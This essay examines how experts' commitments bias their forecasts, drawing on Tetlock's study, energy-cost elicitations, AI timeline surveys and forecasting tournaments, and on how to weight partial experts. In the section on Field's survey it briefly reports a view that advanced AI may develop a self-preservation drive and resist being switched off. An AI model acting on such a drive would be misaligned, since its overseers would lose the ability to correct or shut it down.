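Variability depends only on the questions and equals b(1 − b), where b is the share of events that happened. Calibration error is the average squared gap between a stated probability and how often events given that probability happened. Discrimination measures how well the expert separated likely events from unlikely ones, and is the average squared gap between those frequencies and b.

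Suppose an expert gives 40 events an 80% chance, and 20 of them happen. The expert gives another 60 events a 10% chance, and 12 of them happen. Then b is 0.32 and variability is 0.218. The calibration error is

0.4 × (0.8 − 0.5)² + 0.6 × (0.1 − 0.2)² = 0.042,

and discrimination is

0.4 × (0.5 − 0.32)² + 0.6 × (0.2 − 0.32)² = 0.022,

so the Brier score is 0.238. This expert knows something, because the events they rated likely happened two and a half times as often as the others. But a person who gave every event a 32% chance would have scored 0.218. The expert's overconfidence cost more than the knowledge was worth.

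Tetlock's main finding was also overconfidence. He describes political experts as "pretty seriously overconfident" in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*. Lehrer says they picked the right answer less than a third of the time, which is worse than guessing, but LeCompte's *Expert Political Judgment*, a review of Tetlock's book, says they barely beat chance. Collins reports in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that simple rules extending recent trends did better than the experts, and that more sophisticated statistical models did much better.

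### Foxes and hedgehogs

Conservatives were about as accurate as liberals, but their politics may still have distorted their forecasts. If each group overrates governments on its own side by the same amount, both get the same average score. Finding that kind of bias requires comparing each group's forecasts about its own side with its forecasts about the other.

Tetlock did find a difference between two styles of thinking. He named them after the fox that knows many things and the hedgehog that knows one big thing, from a line of Greek poetry that the philosopher Isaiah Berlin made famous. Hedgehogs explain most events with a single theory and confidently extend it to new subjects. Foxes combine ideas from many sources and doubt that any one of them explains everything. Most people are somewhere in between. In Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, the journalist Dan Gardner and Tetlock write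 that the two styles also sound different, since hedgehogs preferred "moreover" to "however".

Foxes had better calibration and discrimination than hedgehogs, who predicted too much change. *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock's 2005 book on the study, reports that hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range forecasts in their own specialty. Perhaps hedgehogs, who have one big idea, use extra knowledge mainly to build a more convincing case for it.

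Tetlock also measured how experts changed their minds. Before anyone knew the outcome, he asked some of them how confident they were in their own view of the forces at work, how likely the outcome was if that view was right, and how likely it was if the main rival view was right. Suppose an expert is 80% confident in their own theory. They give an event a 90% chance if the theory is right and a 30% chance if the rival theory is. If the event doesn't happen, their confidence should fall to

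(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 36%.

Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* reports that surprised foxes made about 59% of the prescribed change in belief and hedgehogs 19%. In this example, a typical fox would end at 54% and a typical hedgehog at 72%. In some exercises, hedgehogs moved the wrong way and became more confident. The foxes' figure is close to that of the psychologists in McDiarmid's study when a replication counted against a finding. Scientists who dismiss an unwelcome result can often cite a strong prior belief, but Tetlock's experts could less easily use that defense because he calculated the prescribed change from their own estimates.

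### Excuses after a miss

Experts whose forecasts failed defended them in several ways. Some said they had almost been right. For example, people who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power could point out that the coup of August 1991 might have succeeded. Others said the event would still happen, only later, as Lenat did in effect each time he postponed the date when Cyc would learn by reading. Some blamed an unforeseeable shock or said that a condition of their forecast had not been met. Others argued that overestimating Soviet strength was a safer mistake than underestimating it.

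Any of these defences can be true in a particular case, but experts used them selectively. Those whose forecasts came true seldom said that they had nearly been wrong, or that politics was too unpredictable for the result to mean much. Hedgehogs relied on the defences more than foxes did. Many experts also misremembered their forecasts, claiming to have given the actual outcome a higher probability than they had. Hedgehogs were more prone to this too.

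The economist John Cochrane defended hedgehogs in 2011. Gardner and Tetlock replied in *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (Cato Unbound, 2011) that Tetlock's book or a later symposium had already considered each of Cochrane's defences. One reasonable argument for hedgehogs is that a single strong theory may predict the effects of a price ceiling well even if it predicts next year's news poorly.

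### How closely hedgehogs resemble committed scientists

The hedgehogs in Tetlock's study are the closest measured parallel to scientists committed to a research program. They protect a core idea and explain away failures around it, much as Lakatos described scientists doing. Over many years, they answered the same questions as people with rival theories, and Tetlock recorded how they responded when the rival theory did better.

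Tetlock classified experts by their answers to a questionnaire about how they think, not by how much they had invested in a research program. A physicist can spend thirty years on one program and still draw on many ideas, as Tetlock's "foxes" do, while a student who has invested nothing may explain everything with one big idea. The experts also forecast wars, elections and economies rather than the success of their own theories, so their errors did not come from overrating their own programs or underrating rival ones. And political scientists can do little to make their forecasts come true, while laboratory scientists can hire more people and work longer hours to meet their own predictions.

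### Who is optimistic about new technology

Technology forecasts are closer to the funding agency's question about neural networks. Several governments have collected them in Delphi surveys, in which experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and answer again. Respondents usually rate their own knowledge of each topic, so researchers can compare specialists with people who know less about it.

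*Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight* (Tichy, 2002) found that in a German survey from 1993 and an Austrian one from 1998, the more people said they knew about a topic, the more optimistic they were. Among those who gave themselves the top rating, people in business were more optimistic than people in universities or government. They were especially optimistic that the innovation would happen, would be truly new, and could lead the market.

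Tichy attributes the optimism partly to the experts' involvement and partly to their underestimating how hard it is to get an innovation built and adopted. The gap was largest for organisational innovations and for the least pioneering ones. This fits the second explanation better, because an organisational change depends mostly on persuading people to adopt it, which technical specialists may know little about.

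These results only compare groups, so they can't show who was right. If an innovation arrived sooner than anybody expected, the most optimistic group made the smallest error. Tichy's pattern could also come from Van den Steen's selection effect. Even so, Tichy's advice to mix specialists with people who have different knowledge and employers makes sense if nobody knows in advance which group is wrong.

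Few people have checked old forecasts against what happened. Felix Brandes did so in 2009 for Britain's foresight programme of the 1990s and found that its experts had generally expected developments too soon. Fye (2013) scored a wider collection of technology forecasts and tested whether nine attributes affected their accuracy. Only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect. Quantitative methods were the most accurate, but expert forecasts had the largest number of predicted events that eventually happened. Experts may therefore be better at predicting what will happen than when, which would also describe Simon's forecast about chess.

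### Energy experts who expected too little

Experts on energy technology have often made the opposite mistake. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared earlier forecasts for six technologies with their actual costs in 2019. Some of the forecasts came from expert elicitations, which are structured surveys that ask for a range of possible values as well as a best guess. The rest came from models that extend past trends. One such model, Wright's law, assumes that costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles:

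cost = C₀ × (X / X₀)^(−w),

where C₀ is the cost when total production is X₀, and X is total production later. If w is 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by about 20%, and three doublings cut it almost in half. Another, Moore's law, assumes a fixed percentage fall every year.

The models' ranges contained the true cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' central forecasts were closer for five of the six technologies. But *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, from CMCC, an institute involved in the research, reports that the central forecasts from both methods were too high for five of the six. The researchers warn against generalising, because the study covered at most ten years and the technologies' costs are correlated. The same policies and markets made several of the technologies cheaper at once, so the six results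 amount to fewer than six independent tests.

Wind power experts surveyed in 2015 greatly underestimated how much costs would fall. Wiser, Rand and colleagues, who ran the survey, revisited it in *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021). Between 2014 and 2019, the cost of electricity from onshore wind fell by 28% to 36%, depending on the estimate, and the cost from offshore wind fell by 28% to 49%. Both falls were far larger than the median expert had expected even in a low-cost scenario, which costs were supposed to have only a 10% chance of falling below. Cheaper finance and materials, which the survey had told experts to ignore, explained only a small part of the gap for onshore wind.

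Wind experts have reasons to promote wind power, and Wiser and colleagues list advocacy as a possible source of optimism. But in this case, the experts were too pessimistic about their own technology. As a group, they were not unusually slow to learn from the result, since the experts who answered a new survey in 2020 expected future costs about 50% lower than the 2015 survey had predicted.

The type of organisation an expert worked for was unrelated to accuracy. For onshore wind, experts who knew about whole systems rather than components, or about several regions, did better, like Tetlock's foxes. The more accurate experts had also forecast lower costs and wider ranges. This is weaker evidence of skill than it looks, because every expert forecast the same two outcomes, onshore and offshore costs, and everyone who guessed low looks accurate when costs fall unexpectedly fast.

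Wiser and colleagues calculate that extrapolating the long-term historical trend for onshore wind would have been about as inaccurate as the median expert's forecast. According to *Clean technology cost projections*, a 2025 collection of cost data, recent research still finds many projections too pessimistic, especially for solar panels and batteries.

It may help to ask experts about a technology's design rather than its future costs. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that Sievert and colleagues published in 2024. They asked experts how complex a technology's components were and how much each had to vary from site to site, then used the costs of similar technologies to estimate how fast its costs would fall. When they tested the method on solar and wind power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. Because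 the method based its forecasts on historical data and used experts only to describe the design, hopes or fears about the program were less able to affect the result.

### Whether an expert's employer predicts the error

Anadon, Nemet and Verdolini (2013), in *The future costs of nuclear power using multiple expert elicitations*, compared 67 nuclear experts' estimates of what reactors would cost in 2030. Industry experts' estimates were about a third higher than academics', and those from public institutions were about 14% higher than academics'. If financial interest made experts optimistic, the industry estimates should have been lower than the academic ones. The result is the opposite of Tichy's finding about business.

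Anadon and colleagues suggest that industry experts think more about labour, licensing and materials. Experts in the United States expected costs about 22% lower than Europeans did, perhaps because Europe had more recent experience of building reactors over budget. The forecasts are for 2030, so nobody can score them yet. But the two reactors completed in Georgia in 2023 and 2024 cost more than twice their original budget, so the industry experts' caution looks sensible so far. Seventeen of the experts met to discuss their answers, but only a few changed their estimates, and those changes were slight.

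The same economists, Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini, then covered more technologies in *Quantifying the effects of expert selection and elicitation design on experts’ confidence*, which combined 16 elicitations of 169 experts. The table compares the experts' best-case estimates, meaning costs they saw only a 10% chance of beating.

| Technology | Academics compared with industry | Public institutions compared with industry |
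|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | More optimistic | More optimistic |
| Carbon capture | More optimistic, from very few estimates | No clear difference |
| Biofuels | More pessimistic | More pessimistic |
| Electricity from plant matter | No clear difference | More optimistic |
| Solar power | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Nemet and colleagues think recent experience, which people recall easily, explains the forecasts better than a general tendency for industry to promote its own products. That tendency would have made industry the most optimistic group throughout. Companies trying to build reactors had seen few projects go ahead, while solar companies had watched their market grow.

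The economists also measured confidence by dividing the gap between an expert's worst and best cases by the central estimate. Academics' ranges were about 12% wider than industry experts' ranges, mostly because of nuclear power. The survey method made a bigger difference, with in-person interviews producing ranges about 33% wider than online or postal surveys, mainly because interviewed experts gave lower best cases. An interviewer may prompt experts to imagine breakthroughs they would otherwise leave out, but experts who agree to an interview may also be more open-minded to begin with.

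A forecaster's employer is only a rough guide to their commitment to a technology. A professor who has spent a career designing one kind of reactor may be more committed to it than someone at a power company that could buy gas turbines instead. The participants in these elicitations also made forecasts mainly about technologies they worked on, so the results can't be used to measure pessimism about competing ones.

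### The certainty trough

*The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) does cover people committed to rival technologies. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie plots uncertainty about a technology against distance from the people who produce knowledge about it. He argues that these producers have some doubts, because they know about the awkward tests and questionable assumptions. Uncertainty falls to its lowest point, the trough, among users and loyal backers, who mostly see the finished results. It is highest among people who distrust the technology's supporters or are committed to a rival.

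MacKenzie, who studied missile guidance, found that the engineers who estimated a missile's accuracy knew how much they had to assume, while officers and managers who relied on the missile tended to accept the estimates. Supporters of manned bombers, which competed with missiles for funding, were among those who doubted the estimates most.

If MacKenzie is right, an agency that wants to know a technology's weaknesses should ask the people who test it rather than those who manage or sell it. The nuclear estimates fit this advice fairly well, since the people closest to construction expected the highest costs. Tichy's surveys fit less well, because the people who rated their own knowledge highest were the most optimistic, although some of them may have been managers or backers rather than researchers. The trough also describes only how sure people are, so the rivals' doubts could still be justified,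 and the engineers' doubts could be excessive, as they were for wind power.

Myanna Lahsen tested the idea on climate models by interviewing and observing modellers and the atmospheric scientists they worked with. She found it hard to separate producers from users, because many groups contribute to a model. A modeller may write the code for clouds but take the ocean code from another laboratory, and so be both a producer and a user of parts of the same model.

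Lahsen also found that modellers were sometimes worse than some users at noticing their models' shortcomings. Those users could compare a model with what they knew about the real atmosphere, whereas someone who has spent years building it may come to think in its terms. This is a reason to ask knowledgeable outsiders as well as insiders about a program's flaws. But a model can still forecast well when its builders have missed a flaw. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 projections of global warming from models published between 1970 and 2007, and found that 14 were consistent with observed warming after allowing for differences between the assumed and actual levels of emissions and other influences on the climate.

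## What surveys and tournaments on AI show

Since the 1950s, AI researchers have been predicting when machines will match human intelligence. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, made an early attempt to compare their predictions. They worked from a collection of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, so a prediction of "between 2020 and 2040" would count as 2030.

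Armstrong and Sotala used the dates to test two popular theories about forecasters. The first is that people expect human-level AI just before they die, in time to save them. This was wrong, since only 12 of the 55 forecasters whose lifespan could be estimated chose a date within five years of their expected death. The second is that people always put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, soon enough to make their work seem important but too late for them to be embarrassed if they are wrong. This fit the data better, with 34 of the 95 predictions falling 16 to 25 years ahead. Experts made 34% of their predictions in that range and non-experts 39%, and Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the two groups' predictions were indistinguishable.

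Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data did not record who was an expert. The column used for the comparison recorded how each person arrived at a prediction, and "expert authority" was one of eight possible entries, so an expert who gave an argument counted as a non-expert. Five people, including Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks, were counted as both. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in a post with the same title, and pointed out that Grace could find the error because he and Armstrong had made their data public.

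AI predictions appear to differ depending on what the forecasters worked on. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives each group's median year for predictions made since 2000, and a companion page gives the number of predictions.

| Group | Predictions | Median year for human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
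| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

In the companion page, *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, AI Impacts suggests a cause much like Van den Steen's selection effect. People who already expect general AI soon are more likely to make it their career, so bias could explain much of the 18-year gap between the two groups of researchers, though AI Impacts accepts that expertise could explain it too. The groups are tiny, and their members made the predictions at different times over at least 12 years. The gap also can't show which group was wrong, because the researchers who look most biased will have made the better forecast if machines reach human level by 2033.

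People who publish a predicted date may also differ from colleagues who give one only when asked. In 1973 the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 63 experts working in or around AI. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a post written on Sotala's behalf, reports that 17 expected human-level AI within 20 years, 20 chose 50 years and 26 chose more than 50. These answers were much more cautious than the published predictions. The 17 were wrong, as Simon was, but they were a minority even when the field's leaders were making famous promises.

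### The 2022 tournament

A forecast that gives only a date has no probability to score, and most of the dates that Armstrong and Sotala collected were still in the future when they wrote, so they couldn't yet be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to fix both problems with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease, and 80 superforecasters, generalists who had forecast accurately in earlier tournaments. They discussed their forecasts in teams, wrote down their reasons, and could win money for persuading others.

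By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to what happened on four AI questions, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The first three questions are about scores on standard tests for language models.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
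| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

AI progress surprised both groups. If we treat each row as a yes-or-no question, the experts' average Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. But the four rows are not independent tests, because the same improvements in language models helped with all of them.

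The experts did better on AI because they expected faster progress. Experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters did in climate technology, but there they were less accurate as a result. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. This matches Tichy's finding that people who know a technology well are more optimistic about it. Since their optimism helped in only one of the two fields, it is not a reliable sign of either knowledge or bias.

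Across all 38 questions, experts forecasting in their own field were about as accurate as superforecasters. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

However, individual participants failed to beat two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median did not beat extending the trend.

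### Why the two groups disagreed about 2100

The tournament also asked about disasters by the end of the century. The table combines the AI forecasts that Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute reported with the totals for all causes in the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. A catastrophe means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction includes the population falling below 5,000.

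| Median forecast for 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

The institute had hoped that accuracy on the early questions would show whose long-range forecasts to trust, but the two turned out to be unrelated. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero. This is weak evidence that no connection exists, because luck has a large effect on anyone's score over 38 questions. Suppose that skill explains only 20% of the variation in scores. A true correlation of 0.3 between skill and views on risk would then appear as

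0.3 × √0.2 = 0.13,

which would not be statistically significant with 169 participants.

Four months of discussion hardly changed either group's mind. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their existing views, especially on questions that would not be settled soon enough to prove them wrong. In support, they report that participants who were very worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else would be.

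But someone can consistently hold extreme views about 2100 and ordinary ones about 2024. A person who thinks very advanced AI would probably be lethal need not disagree with a sceptic about next year's test scores. After the tournament, the institute asked some participants to assume that general AI would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' before this assumption and six times after it, so most of the disagreement seems to be about what advanced AI would do rather than when it will arrive.

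The discussions may also have been too poor to persuade anyone. Participants who commented on the announcement remembered hastily written notes, teams made up mostly of anonymous users, and waits of more than a week for a reply. One suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn. If Mercier and Heintz are right that people reason best when arguing with a capable opponent, these exchanges were too slow to be a good test of whether argument works.

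The experts were also an unusual sample. One reader, quoting the institute's report, writes that about 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Another reader gives dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. Experts who volunteer to discuss the end of the world for months, and who don't drop out, may be more worried about it than their colleagues.

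The superforecasters did better on another measure, which was how well people predicted other participants' forecasts. The institute rewarded this on the long-range questions because it could not wait until 2100 for the answers. The people who did it best gave lower estimates of risk. However, the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, and they were no better than experts at predicting experts. Hadshar and the institute point out that superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. They could predict one another well even if they all shared the same error.

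Estimates of small probabilities like these also depend on how the question is worded. In a separate survey of the public, asking about extinction in odds ("1 in 1,000") instead of percentages lowered the estimates by a factor of about a million. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be weaker among tournament participants, but nobody had tested this.

### A panel sorted by occupation

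In June 2025 the institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which makes new forecasts every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three rounds. The panel has 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people in industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

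Murphy and colleagues found that the four groups of experts made similar forecasts, with only small differences, although many people assume that economists are sceptical about AI and employees of AI companies are enthusiastic. They compared each pair of groups on every question about the speed of AI progress. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 20.

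This doesn't show that commitment to a research program has no effect, because people with the same occupation can belong to rival programs. One computer science professor may train ever larger language models, while another has spent a career on symbolic reasoning. Only 20 of the 76 industry panelists worked for one of five leading companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and someone at a smaller firm may have no stake in which methods succeed.

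Averaging the panel's forecasts by occupation could conceal a division between experts who believe in scaling and those who doubt it. If half the members of every occupation believed in scaling and gave a milestone an 80% chance, while the other half doubted it and gave 20%, every occupation would average 50% despite the gap of 60 percentage points. Such a division is possible because the panel's members disagree a great deal. Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the total variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts and 49% to each expert's own uncertainty.

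The panelists' written reasons come closer to showing which program they favour. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) covers a question about whether AI will help solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Experts who thought this unlikely often argued that language models could not do it in principle, and several thought that success would need a new design combining neural networks with symbols. Most of those who gave high probabilities expected steady improvements to existing models to be enough, especially with tools for checking proofs. These are the two sides of the dispute over scaling, and both probably include people from every occupation. However, the written reasons don't show how much the panelists have invested in the programs they favour.

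One of the panel's best-known results was originally misreported. The institute had described three scenarios for AI progress by 2030: slow, moderate and rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. The report originally said that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance. But the question had asked what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled that scenario. An expert who was sure that 23% of the panel would choose it would answer 23%, while seeing no chance that a majority would.

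The institute corrected the wording in November 2025 after readers pointed this out. The 23% is therefore a forecast of colleagues' opinions, which researchers don't always judge well. The language researchers surveyed in 2022, for example, greatly overestimated their colleagues' confidence in scaling.

### Early results from the panel

In August and September 2025, the median expert on the panel gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems, in November 2026. If this proof resolves all three questions as "yes", the median forecasts have Brier scores of 0.81, 0.64 and 0.16.

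The 2027 forecast could still score well if the question requires a prize to be awarded. The Clay Mathematics Institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding one, so the answer for 2027 would be no, and a forecast of 10% would score 0.01. Some panelists gave low probabilities because of this wait, so their forecasts are a poor guide to what they thought of AI.

The experts disagreed widely about 2030. A quarter of them gave at least a 50% chance, and another quarter gave 10% or less. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25, and a forecast of 10% scores 0.81. Many of the optimists had relied on a statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one of the problems, later identified as the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. Pessimists tended to ignore or dismiss corporate announcements. This led to worse forecasts on this question, although it is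 usually sensible to distrust a company that is advertising its own work.

A single proof is not enough to conclude that everyone who gave 10% was biased. The pessimists' forecast and their reason for it should also be judged separately. If the proof depended on a kind of system that did not exist in 2025, a panelist who said that year's models could never produce one would have made a bad forecast for a partly correct reason. Armstrong and Sotala had used this same problem in 2012 to illustrate how much harder it is to predict an insight than the results of steady work.

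The panel's forecasts of AI's performance on software tasks went out of date even faster. The evaluation group METR measures the length of the tasks an AI system can complete by how long a skilled person would need for them. In a survey open from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panelists forecast the longest tasks that any system would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. When the survey opened, the longest were 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model, which already exceeded the public's year-end forecast and was within half an hour of the other two.

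The experts' forecasts also imply that progress would soon slow sharply. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by December 2026 means doubling about every seven months, but the median expert did not expect eight-hour tasks until 2030, which means doubling only about once every three years after 2026. Medians from separate questions need not fit together perfectly, but there is no sign of such a slowdown in the first forecast. Superforecasters expected eight-hour tasks by 2028, and the public by 2037.

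As part of the same survey, the institute asked panelists in 2025, and again nine months later in 2026, how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much as the experts' but stayed lower. There is no calculation like McDiarmid's for how much these ratings should have changed, so it's impossible to tell from the figures whether anyone changed their mind too slowly.

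Superforecasters have a stake in some AI questions. An earlier survey asked them when AI, a competitor to their own approach, would beat them at forecasting. Good Judgment, a company whose business depends on superforecasters' reputation, disputed the published summary of the survey in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026).

### Who thinks existing methods are enough

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 researchers on whether existing machine-learning methods could produce general AI, defined as a system better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Only 27% agreed. The table gives average agreement with this and three other statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

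| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing methods can produce general AI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| General AI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AI off if it behaves badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

The industry staff who build products with these methods had the least faith in them, the opposite of what we would expect if people were simply optimistic about their own program. The believers were safety researchers, who study how to prevent AI from causing harm. Their work matters most if general AI is coming soon, and this professional stake may have influenced their forecasts. But people who already expected general AI soon would also have had more reason to go into safety research, and the survey can't distinguish these explanations.

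Field recruited most of the safety researchers through a single fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded his survey. These researchers may have learned their views from one another. Every average in their column is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered these questions. With a sample that small, the true gap between safety researchers and academics on existing methods could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 2.1 points.

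The other respondents were mostly authors of papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Field emailed 1,090 people in all and estimates that 10% responded, so people with strong opinions about AI safety may be overrepresented. The AAAI survey of AI researchers had a similar problem.

Field describes two views of AI among the respondents. In the first, AI is a controllable tool that will have no goals of its own, people can switch it off, and talk of catastrophe is exaggerated. In the second, advanced AI is an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself, and researchers should worry about catastrophe. Many respondents could hold some beliefs from each view, because Field identified the views by looking for correlated answers and counted correlations as low as 0.25. At that level, one answer accounts for about 6% of the variation in another.

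Field suggests that sceptics often doubt the risks because they don't know the research on AI safety. Respondents who knew the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with different goals would all seek things like self-preservation, were less likely to call the risks overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, and people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Field also randomly gave each respondent one of four short texts, three warnings about advanced technology and one ordinary news article about AI. None of the texts changed opinions much, but each took less than five minutes to read, so the experiment was a weak test of how thorough knowledge of the research would affect opinions.

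## How to weight an expert who is informed but partial

The funding agency must decide how much to rely on the symbolic AI researcher's forecast about neural networks. It could instead ask someone with no stake in either program, but that person will probably know less. The better choice depends on how far the committed expert's forecasts lean in one direction and how widely each expert's forecasts scatter.

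### Bias and variance

Suppose the agency wants to know how many years neural networks need to reach a milestone. On questions like this, the committed expert's answers are 0.6 years too long on average, which is the expert's bias. The answers also scatter around their own average, with a variance (the average squared distance from it) of 0.5. An expert's expected squared error is

bias² + variance,

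which here is 0.6² + 0.5 = 0.86. A neutral expert has no bias but knows less, and so has a variance of 1.2. The agency would do better to believe the committed expert. That remains true until the squared bias exceeds 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7, at a bias of about 0.84 years.

This threshold matters only if the agency can ask just one person. If the two experts' errors are independent and the agency gives the committed expert a weight of w, the expected squared error of the combined answer is

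0.86w² + 1.2(1 − w)².

The combined forecast has its lowest squared error, 0.50, when the committed expert gets 58% of the weight. A plain average of the two answers is almost as good, at 0.52. Combining the answers still helps when the committed expert is the less accurate of the two. With a bias of one year, that expert's squared error is 1.5, but the best combination gives them 44% of the weight and has a squared error of 0.67.

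If the agency knows the direction and size of the bias, it should correct for it. Subtracting 0.6 years from every answer leaves an error of 0.5, less than half the neutral expert's. Subtracting any amount less than twice the true bias would still reduce the error. The agency could estimate the bias from the expert's past forecasts. In this example, even two past forecasts would reduce the expected error to 0.5 + 0.5/2 = 0.75, assuming the bias stays the same from one question to the next.

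The direction of an expert's bias isn't obvious from their job, and correcting in the wrong direction always makes the forecast worse. The wind power experts of 2015 were too pessimistic about their own technology. An agency that expected them to promote wind power and raised their cost forecasts to compensate would have increased an already large error.

When the agency doesn't know the biases, it can look for experts whose biases probably oppose each other. *Modeling individual expertise in group judgments* (2013) gives the example of an environmentalist and a company employee who estimate how a development will affect a natural habitat. Both may be honest and have the same information, yet give quite different answers. If one is biased by +0.6 and the other by −0.4, their average is biased by only +0.1.

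### Shared error

Consulting more experts reduces the scatter in the average, but only the part that the experts don't have in common. Members of one camp learn the same methods, read the same papers and talk to one another, so part of their error is the same. Suppose each expert's error has an individual part with variance 1 and a part shared by the whole camp with variance 0.5. The average of n experts from one camp then has an error variance of

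0.5 + 1/n.

The second term shrinks as the panel grows, but the first doesn't.

| Panel | Error variance if the camps err independently | Error variance if both camps make the same mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 10 experts from one camp | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 100 experts from one camp | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 5 experts from each of two camps | 0.35 | 0.60 |

Ten people from two camps are a better panel than a hundred from one, as long as the camps make different enough mistakes. With these numbers, the correlation between the errors that members of each camp share must be below 0.64. Consulting a second camp doesn't help if it makes the same mistake as the first. In the late 1960s, for example, both Widrow's camp and Minsky's were wrongly pessimistic about training hidden layers, so consulting both would not have corrected an agency's forecast.

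Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limits "tend to be remarkably low". Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, give the formula. If the errors of every pair of J experts have a correlation of ρ, the experts are worth

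J / [1 + (J − 1)ρ]

independent experts. In the example, the shared part makes up 0.5 of a total variance of 1.5, so ρ is one-third and a hundred experts are worth 2.9. No number of experts from that camp could be worth more than three.

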